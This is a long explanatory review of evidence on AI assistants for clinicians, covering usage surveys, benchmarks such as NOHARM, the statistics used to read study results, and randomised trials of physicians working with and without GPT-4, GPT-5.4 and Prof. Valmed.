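# AI assistants for clinicians: the evidence on safety, accuracy and benefit to patients

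## What these assistants are and how they can be tested

AI assistants for clinicians are machine-learning programs that give a health professional advice or information about a particular patient and leave the decision to that professional. The behaviour of a machine-learning program comes from patterns in a large body of data, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. The assistants are a type of clinical decision support, which is any software that offers patient-specific advice at the time of a decision. Clinics used such software for many years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models (LLMs) are a newer component. They are trained on large amounts of text and can process a doctor's free-text note and write a reply to it.

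### Kinds of tool

The simplest decision support contains no AI. A rule-based alert appears when a fixed condition is met, such as when a clinician orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built rule-based decision trees for some common conditions into its record system in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the trees alone. Many conditions also had no tree, so clinicians treating them got no help from the system.

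Risk models produce a number, such as the probability that a patient on a ward will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next day. They usually work from structured data such as age, pulse and laboratory values. Their two important properties are discrimination, which is how well they rank patients by risk, and calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% go on to have the event. LLMs have not replaced these models. *Implementing Large Language Models in Health Care* (Li, Fu and Python, 2025) reviewed 270 studies and suggested that traditional machine learning may suit disease prediction better.

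A chat assistant, such as GPT-4o used through a chat window, answers whatever the clinician types. This text, called the prompt, is all the information the model has about the patient in a plain chat window. The same prompt can produce different answers because the model generates words partly at random.

Retrieval-based clinical tools search medical sources for relevant passages, then have an LLM write an answer from them. OpenEvidence, a widely used American product, works this way, drawing on curated sources and citing them, as the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes. A citation lets the clinician check the answer, but it does not guarantee that the answer reports the source correctly.

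All of these chat and search tools respond only when a user asks a question. An embedded assistant, such as Penda's AI Consult, is built into the patient's record and displays comments automatically. Clinicians had to click to use an earlier version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

The last kind, record search and summary tools, gives no advice. These tools find information such as the most recent kidney test, or condense forty pages of notes into one. They still affect decisions, because a clinician who relies on a summary will miss whatever it left out. These kinds of assistant overlap, and commercial products often combine several.

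### How many clinicians use them

Survey figures depend heavily on what is counted as use. The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, leads with a figure of 81% and presents it in the summary as current use. That figure combines the 72% of respondents who had brought at least one AI application into their practice with another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The 72% is the better measure of use. It compares with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, although the questionnaire's list of applications also grew from 15 to 17.

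Much of that use involves summarising information rather than advising on a patient's care. In the same survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 28% used it to summarise charts. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported in November on a later survey by Doximity, in which more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily. The survey also found a shift from administrative work towards clinical questions. Doximity runs an online network for physicians and offers them AI tools, so it has an interest in a high figure.

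Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. In October 2026 *JAMA* published an analysis of about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the questions, and diagnosis for 13.9%. *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the blog Nonalgorithmic, adds that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence, and that clinicians often asked about specialties other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. The logs cannot show whether the answers were right or whether anyone's care changed.

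The logs do allow a check on OpenEvidence's much-repeated claim that over 40% of US physicians, about 400,000, consult it daily. Physicians made up 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians in the logs, or 58%. If they were also 58% of the monthly users in June 2026, about 411,000 physicians used the tool at least once that month. Nearly all of them would have had to use it every day to match the company's figure, which dates from months earlier, so the company was probably using "daily" loosely.

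### One consultation, step by step

In this invented example, the patient is a 62-year-old market trader who has had pain in her right knee for three weeks. Her clinic uses an embedded assistant modelled on Korom and colleagues' description of AI Consult.

The clinician types the complaint, the blood pressure and the examination findings. When the cursor leaves the field, the software sends the record as it stands to an LLM. A few seconds later a green tick appears, meaning the review found no concerns. The software shows the tick because, in testing at Penda, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was still coming. The clinician diagnoses osteoarthritis, enters ibuprofen three times a day, and leaves the medicines field, which starts another review.

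The model receives more text than the clinician typed, because the software adds standing instructions to the patient's record. These instructions describe the clinic, summarise the local guidelines, tell the model to review the treatment plan, define what should count as green, yellow or red, and give a few worked examples of each. The record follows, with the patient's age, her high blood pressure, the lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide she takes for it, and a blood test from two months ago that showed kidney function well below normal.

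The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Here the colour is red. The reason is that ibuprofen can harm kidneys that already work poorly, and that her two blood pressure medicines add to the danger. The suggested action is to stop the ibuprofen, consider paracetamol and repeat the kidney test.

A red result opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she does not have to follow the advice in it. She can accept the advice and prescribe paracetamol. She can also adapt it. For example, if the patient says paracetamol did not help last year, the clinician can choose an anti-inflammatory gel, from which much less of the drug reaches the kidneys, and book the blood test. Or she can close the window and leave the ibuprofen in place. If she changes the prescription, the software runs the review again.

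The timing of an assistant's review affects how useful it is. Penda's developers first tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was uncomfortable.

Tailoring care means choosing treatment for the individual patient rather than for the average person with the same diagnosis. In the same consultation, ibuprofen would be an ordinary treatment for a painful knee, but the patient's blood test, other illness and current medicines are reasons to avoid it. Her history with paracetamol, the obvious substitute, is a reason to avoid that too. The choice also depends on her preferences, since she will not take anything that makes her drowsy at her stall, and on local resources, since advice to see a physiotherapist is useless where there is none.

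An assistant can use only the patient information that is included in its prompt. If a relevant blood test is stored in another hospital's system, the assistant may well show the same green tick beside ibuprofen as it would if it had checked the result and found it normal.

### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

An assistant benefits patients only if its output is correct, the clinician makes a better decision because of it, the patient receives the better care, and the patient has a better outcome as a result.

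Each step can fail on its own. The clinician may dismiss the warning about ibuprofen even if it is right. She may prescribe the gel, but the pharmacy may have none, or the patient may buy ibuprofen on the way home. Even if every step works, the patient may not benefit, because a short course of ibuprofen might not have harmed their kidneys.

An assistant's effect can shrink quickly between detecting errors and preventing injuries. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 visits contain a risky prescription. The assistant flags 80 of them, clinicians change 40, and 36 patients take the safer medicine. If one in 50 of those patients would otherwise have come to harm, the assistant has prevented about 0.7 injuries per 1,000 visits. A trial of several thousand patients would probably miss a benefit that small, even though the assistant detected 80% of the risky prescriptions.

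For this reason researchers often settle for a process measure, which records what clinicians did, such as whether they prescribed appropriately. A patient outcome records what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, because a process measure is easier to attribute to the tool, while an outcome such as death is more meaningful but has many other causes. Evidence on patient outcomes remains scarce. Simon Spichak, a journalist writing for the medical publisher JMIR in 2026, noted a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether these models improve outcomes for patients.

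### Study designs

Different designs test different links.

| Design | What researchers compare | Link tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The tool's answers and a reference answer, on a fixed set of tasks | Correct output | No clinician takes part |
| Randomised test on written cases | Clinicians with and without the tool, on patients described on paper | Better decision | Nobody receives the care |
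| Crossover study | The same clinicians with and without the tool, in varied order | Better decision; also care delivered, if the patients are real | Lessons from the tool carry over into the periods without it |
| Before-and-after study | Care in one place before and after the tool arrived | Care delivered | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Cluster-randomised trial | Whole groups of patients, such as all those of one clinician, assigned by chance | Care delivered and patient outcome | Needs many groups |

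Some benchmarks resemble clinical practice much more closely than others. Early ones used multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) instead used 100 real electronic consultations, in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the test cases were in its training data, or if the patient's record reveals the answer. For example, a test of whether a model can spot sepsis is worthless if the notes already show that the patient received antibiotics for it.

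McKinney and colleagues add a silent deployment between the benchmark and the trial. The tool runs on live records but clinicians don't see its output, so researchers can check the first link on real patients without affecting their care.

Wu and colleagues also tested AI assistance on written cases. Each of 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. In this crossover design, every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians affected all three alike. The main analysis was by intention-to-treat, meaning that each answer stayed in its assigned condition even if the physician never opened the chat. This measures the effect of offering a tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it when uptake is low. It also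 stops the keenest users from selecting themselves into the AI group.

In trials with real patients, assigning each patient separately can let the assistant's advice influence the care of the comparison group. A clinician who sees the ibuprofen warning for one patient may remember it when treating a comparison patient who also has bad kidneys. Assigning whole clinicians or clinics avoids this but reduces statistical power, because patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of total variation that lies between clinicians. With 20 clinicians, 50 patients each and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

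Li and colleagues warn that journals may also favour positive findings. Only 24 of the 270 studies they reviewed reported negative results for LLMs.

### Reading the numbers

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is misleading when a tool is looking for something rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Measuring sensitivity, the share of true cases that a tool detects, reveals the problem because this model's sensitivity is zero.

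Trials often report an odds ratio. Suppose 10 of 100 patients whose clinicians had the assistant were admitted to hospital, against 20 of 100 whose clinicians did not have it. The odds of admission are 10 to 90 (0.11) with the assistant and 20 to 80 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or 0.44. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer events with the assistant. The ratio of the risks is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5, so readers who treat the two ratios as equal will overstate the effect. The two get closer as events become rarer. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the groups, such as age.

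The confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in admissions and, just barely, with no effect (an odds ratio of 1). With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.58. An interval that includes 1 does not show that a tool has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Even when the interval excludes 1, the effect may be too small to matter.

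An assistant can make two kinds of error, which a single score may not distinguish. Recommending ibuprofen to the woman with the bad knee is an error of commission, an action that is wrong for the patient. Failing to recommend the repeat kidney test she needed is an error of omission. If a patient needs five actions and a tool recommends four, of which three are right, it has made one error of commission and two of omission. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that are right, is three quarters, and its recall, the share of needed actions that it recommended, is three fifths.

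A cautious tool can look safe on the first measure by recommending very little. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing in any case. It made no errors of commission, but its inaction could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

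## How accurate the assistants are when tested alone

An accuracy score gives every wrong answer the same weight, but safety depends on how often a wrong answer would hurt a patient if someone acted on it, and how badly. Suppose two tools each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If one tool's ten mistakes are recommending slightly inferior creams for eczema, and the other's are labelling heart attacks as indigestion, the second tool is less safe even though their accuracy is the same.

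### Accuracy and safety measured side by side

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured safety and accuracy separately in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. The team, from universities and university hospitals in Erlangen and Aachen, assembled 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked every wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and a second radiologist from outside the team repeated the labelling. Choosing a marked option counted as a high-risk error. The team then tested 34 models on all 200 questions under six conditions, which differed mainly in the reference material supplied with each question.

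| Reference material | Accuracy | High-risk errors, share of all answers | High-risk errors, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |

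Searching several times gave better accuracy than searching once, but also slightly more high-risk errors, a difference of between one and two questions in 200. A hospital that compared only accuracy would therefore have chosen the set-up with more high-risk errors. Adding a distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

The last column shows that between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in all five conditions, so a large gain in accuracy did remove many dangerous errors. This qualifies the paper's title. But when two products score within a few points of each other, as they usually do when a clinic is choosing between good ones, accuracy is a poor guide to which is safer.

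Asking a model the same question again does little to expose a dangerous answer. Wind and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and used the consistency of its answers as a measure of confidence. This measure averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors without reference material, and 96.8% and 93.0% with several rounds of search. Switching to another model may not help much, since different models often made high-risk errors on the same questions. On the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option without reference material.

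### Why licensing exams stopped telling tools apart

MedQA is the best-known test of LLMs modelled on medical licensing exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score about 99% on it. At that level, two models differ by a few questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys.

Exam questions differ from clinical practice in ways that making them harder would not fix. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) point out that an exam question comes with a complete history and a single best answer, and that every wrong option counts equally. In a clinic, missing a brain haemorrhage does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation. The paper is mainly about software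 that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement, but its criticism of exams applies equally to assistants.

Models score lower on tasks that resemble clinical work than on medical exams. Bedi's Stanford-led team tested nine models on 37 benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 for decision support and from 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. They did badly at calculating medical values from a patient's notes. The newest model dates from February 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the study still shows that a near-perfect exam score does little to guarantee good performance on clinical tasks.

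*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested more recent models on five deliberately difficult cases, with 184 marking criteria in all. Claude Opus 4.7 met 47% of the criteria on average, GPT-5.4 met 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, so a plain count of criteria met would have overstated their performance. Five cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the critical criteria may have been the hardest. The first author works for a consultancy, and the paper presents its findings as preliminary.

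In *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, Goh and colleagues (2026) compiled recent studies in which leading models matched or beat clinicians on selected diagnosis and management tasks. They add that most of these studies used simulated cases and that the results do not establish safety in real care.

Open-ended answers also need a grader, and physicians are too slow and expensive to read tens of thousands of them, so researchers increasingly use other LLMs as judges. Bedi's team compared a jury of three models with clinicians on 56 answers. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. However, an automatic formula that measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer reached 0.44, which makes the jury's result less reassuring. Clinicians often disagree when they rate something as broad as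 completeness on a scale, which limits how well any judge can do. McKinney and colleagues add that a model may favour answers from its own family, and they recommend using a judge from a different family and having people check a sample.

### How NOHARM grades a plan

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) to grade whole management plans and weigh each mistake by the harm it could do. They began with 4,356 electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians sampled these and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically important enough. They changed ages, laboratory values and other particulars so that nobody could identify a patient. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases and slightly adjusted the advice or supplied missing facts in 61% of them. The final set has ten cases from each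 of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and nephrology.

Each case also has ten variants. An LLM proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, and specialists chose ten that should not affect the correct advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a tool's advice changes when it should stay the same.

The team had eight LLMs generate good and bad suggestions for every case to list what a tool might recommend. A physician merged near-duplicates among the 17,278 resulting options, leaving 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

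A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that a tool should recommend the action. Leaving it out is an error of omission, with mild potential harm at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means that a tool should not recommend the action. Recommending it is an error of commission, with mild potential harm at 3, moderate at 2 and severe at 1. Ratings from 4 to 6 mark uncertain actions, which carry no harm. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it so. If one does not, it counts as moderate.

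In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug given by infusion. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She wanted to continue treatment, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in this plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective medicines, and Wu's team presents this as a weaker answer. Both plans are fluent and specific, and a reader without the relevant training might not see which one is dangerous.

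An LLM grades the tool's free-text plan by matching each action in it to the list of rated options, and a second model reviews the matches. Wu's team compared the results with 1,410 judgements by three physicians. Agreement between the grader and the physicians, corrected for chance, was 0.80, and agreement among the physicians was 0.78. These figures are much higher than those for Bedi's jury, probably because the question is narrower. It is easier to decide whether a plan includes a specific action, such as a repeat kidney test, than to judge how complete the plan is.

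### One case scored by hand

Suppose the doctor treating the market trader with the painful knee and poor kidney function writes to ask a specialist what to give her for the pain and what else to do. The options and ratings here are invented, but the weights come from NOHARM: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, with a third of a point for uncertain actions.

| Possible action | Ratings | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
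|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the kidney test this week | 9, 9, 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Give paracetamol | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Test the urine for protein | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach knee exercises | 7, 7, 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| X-ray the knee | 5, 5, 5 | ⅓ | Yes | Yes |
| Give ibuprofen tablets | 1, 1, 1 | 24 | No | No |

Without weights, the two plans score the same. Each makes four recommendations, three of them appropriate, and covers three of the four actions the patient needs, so precision and recall are both 0.75.

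The weights separate them. Plan A's appropriate recommendations add up to 8 + 8 + 1 = 17. All its recommendations, including the X-ray, add up to 17.33, so its weighted precision is 17 ÷ 17.33 = 0.98. The four needed actions add up to 41, so its weighted recall is 17 ÷ 41 = 0.41. NOHARM's main score, the severity-weighted F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.98 × 0.41 ÷ (0.98 + 0.41) = 0.58

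For plan B, precision is 40 ÷ 40.33 = 0.99, recall is 40 ÷ 41 = 0.98, and F1 is 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall.

If plan B also included the ibuprofen, its precision would fall to 40 ÷ 64.33 = 0.62 and its F1 to 0.76. That F1 is still higher than plan A's, although both plans would then contain one severe error. Starting from a perfect plan, leaving out an action lowers F1 more than adding a harmful action of the same weight, because the omission also removes correct advice. It therefore helps to read F1 alongside the other main result, the share of cases with at least one severe error.

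### What the tools scored

The best tool's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst tool's in 24.6%, compared with 37% for an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. Every tool was therefore safer than inaction on these cases, but this is a weak test because a doctor who writes to a specialist usually already has some plan.

In an earlier version of the paper, ten internists worked through 30 of the cases. They could search the literature but not use AI. On a severity-weighted safety scale running to 100, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

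The best tools have improved quickly. In the earlier version, which covered 31 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model made a severe error in about one case in 11.5, while doing nothing led to a severe error in about one in 3.5. The team has since changed its scoring, so error rates from the two versions are not directly comparable. But doing nothing was about three times as risky as using the best model in the earlier version, and it is now almost 13 times as risky as using the best tool.

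Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, partly because of how the test was designed. In the earlier version, 64% of the severe errors made by an adviser that picked actions at random would have been omissions, because the list contained more opportunities for them. For the real models the share was 77%, so they did tend towards omissions, but by less than the raw share suggests. This tendency was stronger in weaker tools than in strong ones.

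In the earlier version, safety scores rose with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Each accounted for only about two fifths of the variation in safety. Safety had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a buyer would learn little from a tool's exam score about how safe its advice is.

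Scores fell when irrelevant details changed. Wu's team took each tool's lowest score on a case as the team added more variants of it, and scores fell less for retrieval-based tools than for general models. Some decline was to be expected, because the lowest of ten results is usually below the lowest of two by chance alone, so the difference between the two kinds of tool is more informative.

The variants add less information than their number suggests, because a tool tends to answer the 11 versions of a case similarly. The team reports that differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation. Under the correction used for trials that assign patients in groups, the 1,100 items are equivalent to roughly 116 to 183 independent ones. The published confidence intervals allow for this, but small differences near the top of the ranking are not very reliable.

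### General models against retrieval-based tools

Retrieval-based clinical tools outperformed the leading general models on the NOHARM benchmark. The general models performed best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan. The clinical tools did not need such instructions, and many seemed to do better without them. The tools' makers have probably built similar instructions into the products already. The gap will be larger for a clinician who types a bare question into a general chat window than for one who writes a careful prompt.

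Other studies reach different conclusions about which kind is better. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a dispute over work by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. Oermann's team found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two retrieval-based products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Their first comparison used 500 questions from public benchmarks, and AI models judged the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the benchmark answers were probably in the general models' training data. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had physicians grade the answers without knowing which tool wrote them.

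OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the NYU team had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped develop the study's data collection and had paid the physicians who graded the answers.

The tasks also differ. A question about a drug dose can be answered by finding the right source, while a NOHARM case requires a plan with many parts. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general model for tricky cases. In his own benchmark, however, the retrieval-based tools did better on the tricky cases.

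Companies have a stake in these rankings. In July, Mullie (2026) announced his employer's NOHARM result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, a month after Wu's team had published 30% of the test cases. A company could train its product on published cases, so the team kept the other 70% private. It also built two systems designed to cheat. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the ranked products showed that pattern.

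NOHARM's funding came mainly from Stanford, US government agencies and foundations. The first author is a paid consultant for Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of the three senior authors consult for Google, whose models do the grading. No author declared ties to Doximity or OpenEvidence. To check for favouritism, the team also tried a Claude model as grader, and it agreed with the physicians about as well as Google's models did. OpenAI's models were the strongest general models whether Google's models or Claude did the grading.

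### Objections to the harm scores

The harm ratings are matters of judgement. Wu's team reports 95.5% agreement among its specialists, but it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action as agreement, even though they range from mild to severe harm. In the knee example, if one physician had rated the kidney test 8 instead of 9, its weight would have fallen from 24 to 8 and plan A's F1 would have risen from 0.58 to 0.80. Such shifts affect every tool on the same case, so the ranking changes less than the scores. The team chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because nearby values gave almost the same ranking, and did not base them on injury data. Most of the raters also work in academic medical centres, where specialists may order more tests than a rural clinic could.

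The automatic grader is also strict. If a plan refers the knee patient to a kidney clinic, most doctors would assume a new blood test, but the grader may record the test as missing. Most of the severe errors are omissions, so this strictness could inflate the main result, as Wu's team acknowledges. It probably does not explain the ranking of the models, because adjusting for answer length or leaving out whole categories of action, such as counselling, barely changed their order.

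Each tool gets one written message and gives one answer. It cannot open the chart, look at a rash or ask the doctor a question. The cases are mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics, so the scores may not apply to a hospital ward or to a routine visit for a sore throat.

The most important limit of NOHARM is that it scores each plan as if the doctor followed it exactly and did nothing else. A score of 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that 2.9% of patients would be injured. Many doctors would question the advice to restart nivolumab, and many would repeat the kidney test without a reminder. Doctors would probably catch harmful recommendations more often than omissions, because they can read and question a recommendation but have to notice an omission themselves.

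NOHARM may overstate how well the tools perform in practice, because specialists had checked every case for missing facts, whereas a busy clinician may type two lines. Selecting clear cases can raise a score considerably. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which the system passed a set confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headache. When researchers cut the history to a fifth of its content, the share of cases that models flagged as too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

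## Whether assistance improves decisions on written cases

An accurate assistant improves a clinician's decisions only if the clinician consults it, gives it the facts that matter, recognises good advice and acts on it. The advice must also add something to what she already knew or would have looked up anyway.

Modest losses at each step can remove most of the possible benefit. Suppose doctors working alone get 60 of 100 cases right, and an assistant can solve 30 of the other 40. If the doctors consult it in 70% of those 30 cases, describe the patient well enough 90% of the time and accept the correct answer half the time, they correct 30 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 9 cases. Their score rises from 60 to 69 instead of 90. The gain is smaller if they also abandon some correct answers because of bad advice.

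Written cases are a convenient way to test this, because many doctors can work on the same patient and nobody comes to harm.

### Two trials of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult diagnostic cases. About half of the physicians were still in specialist training. Both groups could use their usual references and search engines, and one group could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

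The physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30.

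Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose chat transcript survived had used the model, so failure to consult it does not explain the lack of benefit. Goh's team suggested that prompting might explain it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

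A companion trial on treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases that gave information in stages, as in a real illness. Physicians with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone earned 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it.

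Some of that gain came from longer answers, because physicians who wrote more tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the difference to 3.7 points. The GPT-4 group also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time barely changed the result. The scoring rules did not penalize wrong answers. A separate analysis found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. The physicians with GPT-4 included more of the right actions, but there is no sign that their plans were safer.

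### The NOHARM physician study

Both of those trials tested a model that is several generations old. Wu and colleagues ran their randomised study in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, which then scored highest on NOHARM when the prompt asked for a short but complete plan. The 101 participants were generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, and about half worked in academic medical centres. The team recruited them through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 47 already used AI often or daily, so the participants may have been more favourable to AI than most doctors.

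The automatic grader that had scored the AI systems also scored the physicians' 606 management plans, 202 for each level of AI access. Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4, and with their choice of any tools, than with conventional resources alone. Wu's team describes the gains as modest.

The gap was larger between plans written with AI and those written without it, regardless of the physician's access to it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose when to use AI.

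Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages, and they did so for 222 of the 404 plans for which the study allowed AI. Some of the other physicians used different AI products. Those who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and plans written with more messages were not better.

Even physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had not suggested. Wu's team calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those same chats.

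That calculation shows that the physicians and the model made different mistakes, but it probably overstates what they could achieve together. NOHARM's scoring rewards completeness, so adding recommendations usually raises the score. The specialists who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. In practice, a doctor may have good reasons not to order everything on a long list.

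Physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians and the models had almost the same instructions, which asked for a complete plan. But many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, and Wu's team accepts that physicians may not think of these as part of the written answer. The gap in actual care may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

### A certified tool for rheumatology

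The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM assistant made for doctors. It has a European CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the trial as a preprint on medRxiv in 2026. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), they recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each physician worked on three cases taken from published reports: Cogan syndrome (a rare inflammation of the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis (an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever.

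The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% with conventional resources. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the assistant and 39.2% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Physicians were faster with the assistant, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds without it.

Prof. Valmed's own leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases, so the tool was not accurate enough on these cases to correct many mistakes. There were also only three cases, and a different three could have given a different result.

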